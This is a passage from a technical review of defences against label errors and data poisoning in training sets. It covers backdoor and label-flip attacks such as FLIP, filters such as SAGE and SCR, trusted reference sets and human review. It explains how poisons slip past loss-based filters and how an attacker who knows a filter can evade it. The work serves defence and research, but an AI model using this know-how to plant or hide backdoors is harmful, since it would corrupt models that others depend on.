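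Li and colleagues set the cutoff at the average score of a random sample of images that they relabel as an invented class. They acknowledge that this is partly a rule of thumb. It also calibrates the filter to errors that share only their label, and an attacker has no reason to imitate such errors.

### Tracking confidence in the label

Pan and colleagues look at whether the network's confidence in a label is rising, not at how high it is. For an example with the given label a, they record the gap

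d_c(t) = p_a(t) − p_c(t)

for every other class c after each pass t. They then apply the Mann–Kendall test, which compares every pair of passes and finds an upward trend if the later gap is larger in enough of them. After 30 passes, at the 1 per cent significance level that they use, this means about 65 per cent of the pairs. If the gaps for all the other classes show an upward trend, the method treats the label as probably correct.

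A hard valid example can pass this test even if its loss is still high. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by crowd workers, who got about 40 per cent of the labels wrong. For hard images of dogs that were correctly labelled, the probability of "dog" rose faster than that of any other class, while for cats labelled "dog", the probability of "cat" rose slightly faster than that of "dog".

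Pan and colleagues combine the test with an existing filter and keep an example if either method accepts it. On CIFAR-100, they averaged the results over random errors, errors between similar classes, and real human errors. Adding the test to a filter based on loss increased the share of correctly labelled examples it kept from 69.3 to 82.4 per cent. For three other filters, the gain was between 1.6 and 7.1 percentage points. They report that the share of wrong labels among the examples kept did not rise noticeably. When 40 per cent of the labels were wrongly changed to a similar class, adding the test to the loss filter raised the network's accuracy from 65.3 to 68.8 per cent. With random errors, the gains were often small, and in a few cases accuracy fell slightly.

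These results help anyone who wants to keep hard examples, but a hard example is not necessarily rare. Each class in CIFAR-100 has hundreds of images, and what the network learns from other clocks helps it classify a hard picture of a clock. The network gets no such help with an isolated example, so its prediction may contradict the label until it memorizes the example. Both signed entropy and confidence tracking would then treat the example as an error.

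### When the errors agree with one another

Pan and colleagues assume that each example is more likely to have its true label than any other label. *LiLAW* (Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the weight of each example during training instead of deleting any. Its proof that the weights help to separate clean labels from wrong ones relies on a similar assumption, that correct labels dominate. Correct labels can dominate in a data set as a whole but not in one part of it.

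The signals weaken once errors form a pattern. Pan and colleagues explain that if annotators regularly label trucks as cars, the gradients of these errors also add up, and the network learns them quickly. In *Subclass-Dominant Label Noise*, Bai, Han and colleagues (2023) found that networks can rapidly memorize wrong labels early in training when those labels dominate a subclass. Stopping early then fails to keep the wrong labels out. The wrong label is also the majority pattern in a subpopulation attack.

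An attacker can create such a pattern deliberately. Suppose the first half of the data contains the five ordinary points plus G and B, and the second half contains five ordinary points and another copy of B. Continued training on the second half moves the line to a slope of −0.79, with residuals of −1.79 for B and 18.2 for G, so the model retains the poisoned point and forgets the good leverage point. A random split would usually cause the same problem with a backdoor, because about half of the poisoned examples would fall in each part.

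The table extends this reasoning to five kinds of example. The last two rows are predictions, since none of the three methods was tested on poisoned data.

| Example | What similar examples do to its label | Likely behaviour in training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label in a common group | contradict it | network learns it late and forgets it quickly |
| Isolated valid example | nothing, as there are none | network learns it late and forgets it slowly |
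| Isolated wrong label in a rare group | almost nothing | network learns it late and forgets it slowly |
| Backdoor example with many copies | support it | network learns it early and retains it |
| Member of a small, distinctive valid group | support it | network learns it early and retains it |

Maini and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Pan and colleagues all tested their signals on simulated or accidental errors. Few researchers, if any, have tried these signals on deliberate poisoning. Research on such errors and research on poisoning have developed largely separately. *VDC* (2023), which introduced the image-and-text filter of that name, observes that detectors for poison and for wrong labels each work well only on their own problem. *CARE* (2026) describes a similar gap within research on wrong labels, where detectors usually suit either noisy labels or data with many rare classes,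 but not both.

### Evidence from backdoors

More evidence exists on simpler training signals, and it shows that backdoors reverse the usual pattern. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) compared nine attacks and found that in the first few passes, loss fell much faster on backdoored examples than on clean ones, and fastest for the strongest attacks. The trigger always appears with the same label, so it is easier to learn than the features of a real cat or dog. A filter that keeps low-loss examples would therefore keep the backdoor, so *Anti-Backdoor Learning* instead treats the lowest-loss examples as suspicious.

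This reversed filter probably does less harm to rare examples, since many of the valid examples it removes will be easy and common. But the argument that a trigger is just another feature suggests that a small group of valid examples with a distinctive shared feature could still look like a backdoor. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that some clean examples have losses as low as those of poisoned ones, so no fixed cutoff separates the two precisely. Its method trains the network further on the half of the data with the lowest loss while unlearning the rest, which concentrates the poison among the examples with the lowest loss.

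*SEEP* (2024) found a similar overlap in film reviews, where most poisoned sentences had high average confidence but some were mixed in with clean ones. It starts with the most extreme 1 per cent of examples, then searches for others that resemble them. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) examined six attacks and found that the network's internal representations developed differently depending on the attack.

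*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) provides the closest test of label checks against coordinated errors. It studies FLIP, an attack that plants a backdoor by changing labels without altering any training images. The attack changed 1,500 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10. When the trigger was present, one version made the network classify 99.7 per cent of trucks as deer, and another made it classify 94.7 per cent of dogs as cats.

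The trained network's loss partly distinguished false labels from correct ones, with an AUC of 0.893 for the truck attack and 0.757 for the dog attack, but far too poorly for a practical filter. Removing 90 per cent of the false labels would also have deleted 14,382 correctly labelled images in the truck attack and 29,393 in the dog attack.

Dey and Islam then checked how many of each image's nearest neighbours had a different label, using three sets of features (the numbers by which a network represents an image). For the dog attack, the AUC was 0.546 with features from the poisoned network, barely better than chance. It was 0.995 with features from the same kind of network trained on correct labels, and 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without any of the labels. The poison had distorted the features that the check relied on, which is another form of masking.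 Using DINOv2 gives part of the protection of a robust fit, because changing the labels cannot change its features.

The most effective filter tested used DINOv2 to compare each image with the average of its labelled class and the averages of the other classes. It first dropped the most distant 20 per cent of each class so that false labels would distort the averages less. Deleting about 6 per cent of the data and retraining cut the truck attack's success rate from 99.7 to 0.2 per cent, but the dog attack's only from 94.7 to 24.3 per cent. Confident Learning, an established method for finding wrong labels, had a slightly higher AUC on the dog attack (0.959 compared with 0.951), but with the same number of deletions it left a success rate of 67.3 per cent in a run where the class-average filter left 25.7 per cent.

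Overlap between the classes may explain why the dog attack was harder to stop. For 265 of the dog images, at least half of the nearest neighbours were cats, whereas no truck image had deer for half of its neighbours. The neighbour check rates the correct label "dog" as at least as suspicious as the false label "cat" for these dog images, so it can delete a valid but atypical dog and keep the same picture with a false label. Dey and Islam also simulated an attacker who used knowledge of the class-average filter to choose which labels to change. The filter then caught only 1.4 per cent of the false labels in the dog attack, while the cruder neighbour check caught 58.5 per cent.

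## What a small trusted set adds

All the training signals above come from the suspect data, so an attacker who plants enough of it can distort them. A trusted set is a small collection of examples that someone has checked and found clean, and it provides evidence from outside that data. Even one trusted example can settle a question that thousands of unchecked ones leave open. In the small example, the line y = x and the curve that bends down to B both pass through all five ordinary points, and a single verified point at x = 10 would show which is right. A verified point at x = 1 would not help, because both curves pass through it.

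An analyst who assumes a straight line needs less trusted data, because two verified ordinary points determine the line, and the line predicts the output at x = 10. The more flexible the model, the closer the verified examples have to be to the doubtful ones.

### How few verified examples could be enough

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) gives a general argument that a few verified examples can help a lot. Its semi-verified model adds them to list-decodable learning, in which most of the data may be arbitrary. The learner gets a list of m candidate answers from the unverified data, then tests them on the verified examples. The number of verified examples needed grows only with log m, so a list of a million candidates needs about twice as many as a list of a thousand.

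*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that the verified examples can be far fewer than the dimensions of the data. But they are only useful for choosing a candidate from the list, and even the best candidate in earlier algorithms' lists was fairly inaccurate.

The argument also requires the verified examples to come from the distribution that the analyst wants to learn. To choose the right rule for a rare group, the analyst needs some verified examples from that group.

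### SAGE

Most defences that use trusted data use only clean examples, typically 100 to 1,000 of them. Such a defence has to treat anything unlike its clean examples as suspicious, which is bad news for rare valid ones. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, add a few confirmed poisons. Their standard verified set for CIFAR-10 has 22 images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. The method works as follows:

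1. Train a feature extractor on CIFAR-100, a separate data set. At each step, the network predicts the labels of some images from the labels of others, giving more weight to similar images. It therefore learns to place images of the same class close together.
2. Freeze the extractor and compute the features of every suspect and verified image.
3. Compute the cosine similarity sᵢⱼ between each suspect image i and each verified image j.
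4. Score each suspect image by the weighted share of poison among the verified images,

   Σⱼ gⱼ exp(τsᵢⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(τsᵢⱼ),

   where gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and τ is a scale learned in step 1.
5. Remove every image that scores 0.5 or more.

As with DINOv2, the poison cannot distort the extractor's features. An image that is equally similar to all 22 verified images, two poisons and twenty clean, scores only 2/22, or 0.09, so SAGE keeps it. With τ = 13, close to the value in one of Han and colleagues' comparisons, an image has to be about 0.18 more similar to the two poisons than to the clean images before SAGE removes it. SAGE therefore tends to keep unfamiliar images, which protects examples like G but also any poison that doesn't resemble the confirmed ones.

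Han and colleagues tested three clean-label attacks at three strengths each. The attacks slightly alter training images so that the model misclassifies one chosen test image. Each poisoned data set had 500 altered images among 50,000. The table gives the range of average results.

| Method | Images removed | Poisoned images among them | Valid share of removals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 769–995 | 480–500 | 35–51 |
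| Deep k-NN | 205–406 | 19–219 | 46–91 |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 24–105 | 89–98 |
| EPIC, last layer retrained | 9,190–9,290 | 374–481 | 95–96 |
| EPIC, training from scratch | 19,405–20,174 | 57–60 | over 99 |

Deep k-NN removes images whose labels disagree with those of their nearest neighbours. The other two rivals had different aims. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for picking out a small clean subset, which Han and colleagues turned into a filter by discarding the 1,000 images it ranked lowest. EPIC, from *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022), drops examples whose gradients are isolated from the rest of their class. It is meant to find only the poisons that make the attack work. In one of the paper's tests of training from scratch, these were about 8 per cent of the total, which would be 40 out of 500.

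EPIC's low count is therefore less of a failure than it looks, but EPIC also discards a lot of clean data. Against one of the attacks, SAGE and EPIC both cut the success rate to 5 per cent, but SAGE removed 897 images and EPIC removed 20,174, two-fifths of the training set. Removing that many at random would have caught about 200 poisons, more than three times as many as EPIC did. EPIC is also designed to drop isolated examples, which include valid ones such as G.

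In a separate comparison, Han and colleagues found that SAGE removed about 180 to 220 valid images when the verified clean images were balanced across the classes, and 1,500 to 2,200 when they were chosen at random. A random sample of twenty images from ten equally common classes will miss 1.2 classes on average, leaving images from the missing classes without a close clean reference.

SAGE did less well elsewhere. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisons, though this was enough to cut the attack's success rate from 30 to 10 per cent. On CIFAR-10, four backdoor attacks still succeeded 13 to 46 per cent of the time after filtering, down from about 90 to 94 per cent. Han and colleagues also point out that an attacker could make the poisons less alike, though this would weaken the attack somewhat. They did not test this.

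Finding the two confirmed poisons may take more work than any other part of building the verified set. If 1 per cent of the images are poisoned, an expert has to examine about 200 random images to find two. At the poisoning rate in the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model, the expert would have to read more than a million documents.

### Keeping the trusted set clean

Trusted sets can themselves contain poison. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that caught 99.95 per cent of poisoned images when it had 100 clean references. With one poisoned image among the 100, it caught only 3.11 per cent. The detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) was less fragile. Its AUC was 0.984 with a clean trusted set and stayed above 0.87 when 5 per cent of the set carried the same trigger as the attack.

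Careful inspection can miss many poisoned images. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 professional data labellers and gave each of them 1,000 small CIFAR-10 images, 100 of them poisoned. The labellers caught about 92 per cent of images with wrong labels, but missed over 86 per cent of those with correct labels but altered pictures. They also rejected 9 per cent of the clean images. If 1 per cent of a data set is poisoned, a random sample of 100 images has a 37 per cent chance of being entirely clean. Choosing 100 images that pass inspection, with the labellers' error rates for altered pictures, raises that chance to only 39 per cent.

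### SCR

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, use clean references alone, but they do not treat every departure from them as suspicious. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and use one of its layers to compute a feature vector h for each image.
2. For each suspect image, find the weighted average of the clean reference vectors of the same class that comes closest to h. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1.
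3. Subtract this reconstruction from h to get the remainder, the part that the references cannot account for.
4. In each class, look for a shift that many remainders share. The method fits two clusters to them, one centred at zero and one free to move.
5. Compare the sizes of these shifts across classes, and continue only with classes where the shift is far above the median.
6. In those classes, measure how far each remainder extends in the shared direction, and remove the images that go further than clean references plausibly would.

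Valid images often leave large remainders too, because a few references cannot represent every pose and background. If the references have inputs between −2 and 2, no weighted average of them reaches x = 10, so G and B each leave a remainder of 8. The size of the remainder, like the hat value, therefore does not distinguish G from B. SCR instead looks for a direction that many examples share, as Sever does. The shift that a trigger causes is one such direction, and a single valid example has little effect on the direction SCR finds.

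Yang and colleagues tested twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on each of two other data sets, with 30 references per class. The table gives averages over the attacks.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference images | 300 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Poison caught (%) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Valid images removed (%) | 1.96 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Poison caught using the size of the remainder (%) | 70 | 16 | 25 |
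| Valid images removed without step 5 (%) | 47 | 56 | 63 |

The last two rows show how much the method depends on its shared direction and its comparison of classes. Without step 5, it finds chance patterns in clean classes and removes about half of the valid data. With step 5, it removed nothing from the three data sets when they contained no poison, whereas Li and colleagues' TraceGuard removed 5 to 20 per cent of clean data.

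SCR's low false positive rates can still mean a large loss for one class. SCR removes images only from the classes it continues with after step 5, which should usually be just the attacked class. On CIFAR-100, its false positive rate of 0.43 per cent amounts to about 210 valid images, and a class has only 500. If they all came from the attacked class, it lost about two-fifths of its valid images. After retraining, accuracy on the attacked class was 2.3 to 3.6 percentage points lower than if SCR had removed only the poison, although overall accuracy hardly differed.

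Detection also gets worse with very few references per class. The method assumes that the attacker targets a single class. Targeting many classes at once would raise the median shift, which could hide the attack from step 5.

The main danger to rare valid examples is belonging to a subgroup that the references lack. Members of that subgroup would leave similar remainders, just as poisoned images do. If the subgroup were large enough to make its class stand out, SCR would probably remove the subgroup.

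### Reducible holdout loss

An earlier method shows more directly what happens to examples that the reference data do not cover. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, wanted to speed up training on noisy web data, not to remove poison. They train a small reference model on a holdout set, which is data kept apart from the main training set. At each step of the main training, they draw a large batch of examples, score each one by its reducible holdout loss, and train on only the top tenth. The score is

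L[y | x; Dₜ] − L[y | x; Dₕₒ],

where the first term is the loss of the current model, which has trained on the data Dₜ so far, and the second is the loss of the reference model, which has trained on the holdout set Dₕₒ. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the label, so the score equals the logarithm of the reference model's probability divided by the current model's. The table uses made-up probabilities to show what this does.

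| Example | Current model | Reference model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, already learned | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Ordinary, not yet learned | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| Wrong label | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Rare and valid, similar examples in the holdout set | 0.02 | 0.60 | 3.4 |
| Rare and valid, nothing similar in the holdout set | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

When the trusted set has good coverage, the score separates a rare valid example from a wrong label better than the loss alone, because both have the same loss under the current model. Without coverage, they also get the same score, and training skips both.

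Mindermann and colleagues intended the method to give low priority to unusual inputs, because learning them does little to reduce the average test loss. On Clothing-1M, a set of a million clothing images from the web, it needed 18 times fewer training steps than random selection and was 2 percentage points more accurate at the end. In another test, they kept all the images from 20 classes of CIFAR-100 and only 6 per cent of those from the other 80. The method then chose somewhat fewer images from the scarce classes than random selection did. They warn that the method could neglect minority groups, and suggest trying a holdout set that represents all groups fairly.

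Later results partly confirm the concern. Bankes, Bogunovic and colleagues (2023), in *REDUCR*, measured accuracy on each model's worst class. On Clothing-1M, reducible holdout loss had a worst-class accuracy of 27.8 per cent, compared with 39.2 per cent for random selection, even though its average accuracy was higher. On CIFAR-10 it beat random selection on both measures, so the harm is not inevitable. Bankes and colleagues' own method gives more weight to classes on which the model does badly, and raised worst-class accuracy on Clothing-1M to 53.9 per cent. However, it needs class labels, so it cannot help a rare subgroup that nobody has labelled.

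The same issue arises with language models. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that its selection picks up the characteristics of the holdout set. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) found that scores estimating each example's value to a model were often lower for under-represented groups.

### What a random trusted set misses

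SAGE, SCR and reducible holdout loss all work best near their reference examples, and a random trusted set contains few examples from rare regions, if any. If a subgroup makes up a share α of the data, a random trusted set of n examples misses it entirely with probability

(1 − α)ⁿ.

A randomly drawn trusted set of 500 examples has about a 61 per cent chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of containing no examples from a subgroup that makes up 0.1 per cent of the data. Such a subgroup is not especially rare, since it would have a thousand members in a data set of a million examples.

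| Size of trusted set | Chance of missing a 0.1% subgroup | Chance of missing a 0.01% subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 74% |
| 30,000 | practically 0 | 5% |

One example may not be enough either. SCR uses 30 examples for each class, and a random sample would need about 30,000 examples to include that many from the 0.1 per cent subgroup.

A trusted set can control the overall number of false positives without protecting any particular subgroup. Dey and Islam used 1,000 trusted images to set cutoffs at which a filter should flag 2 per cent of clean images, and the results were close to that target. Of 48,500 correctly labelled images, the class-average filter flagged about 980 against the truck attack, and the neighbour check flagged about 910 against the dog attack. (The share of false labels caught was much less predictable, at 98.5 and 38.8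 per cent respectively.) But a subgroup that makes up 0.1 per cent of the data would have only one member on average among the 1,000 trusted images, so a filter could remove the whole subgroup and hardly change the measured false-positive rate.

Inane, Haghifam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Data Selection*, prove a related limit for choosing a small subset of the data to train on. In the long-tailed problems they construct, a good subset exists, but any method for finding one can have an error of at least order n/(n + v), where n is the number of training examples and v the number of reference examples. The error becomes small only when the reference set is much larger than the training set. The theorem covers subsets of less than a third of the data, so it does not apply to a filter that removes a few per cent. The cause is similar, though, because the reference data contain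 no information about most of the rare groups that matter.

### Targeted sampling and human review

The obvious remedy is to choose the trusted examples deliberately. Suppose the data contain 100 known subgroups of 0.1 per cent each. A random trusted set of 500 misses about 61 of them on average, while checking five examples from each subgroup also uses 500 examples and misses none. The difference between SAGE's balanced and random clean sets suggests the benefit can be large. Verified examples also help resolve the tie in the subpopulation theorem, because they show which of two conflicting sets of labels is genuine.

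This requires knowing what the subgroups are. Labels, languages and source websites are a good start, and a defender could also group similar examples automatically and check a few from each cluster. These checks would include any cluster made up entirely of poison. Poison hidden inside an otherwise valid cluster is harder to find. If it makes up 10 per cent of the cluster, five random checks will miss it 59 per cent of the time.

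The other remedy is to have people review the examples a filter flags before anyone deletes them. Reviewers then check the examples where a mistake is most likely, and there can be few enough to be manageable. For instance, SAGE flagged fewer than 1,000 of 50,000 images.

Whether review helps depends on the attack. Suppose a filter flags 900 images, half of them poisoned, and the reviewers make errors at the rates Zeng and colleagues measured. If the poisoned images have wrong labels, the reviewers restore about 410 of the 450 valid images and let about 40 poisoned ones back in. If the attacker altered only the pictures, they restore as many valid images but let about 390 poisoned ones back in. Reviewers who knew that half the images were poisoned might be more suspicious, but they still couldn't see the alterations. To catch these attacks, they would need forensic tools or records of where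 each image came from.
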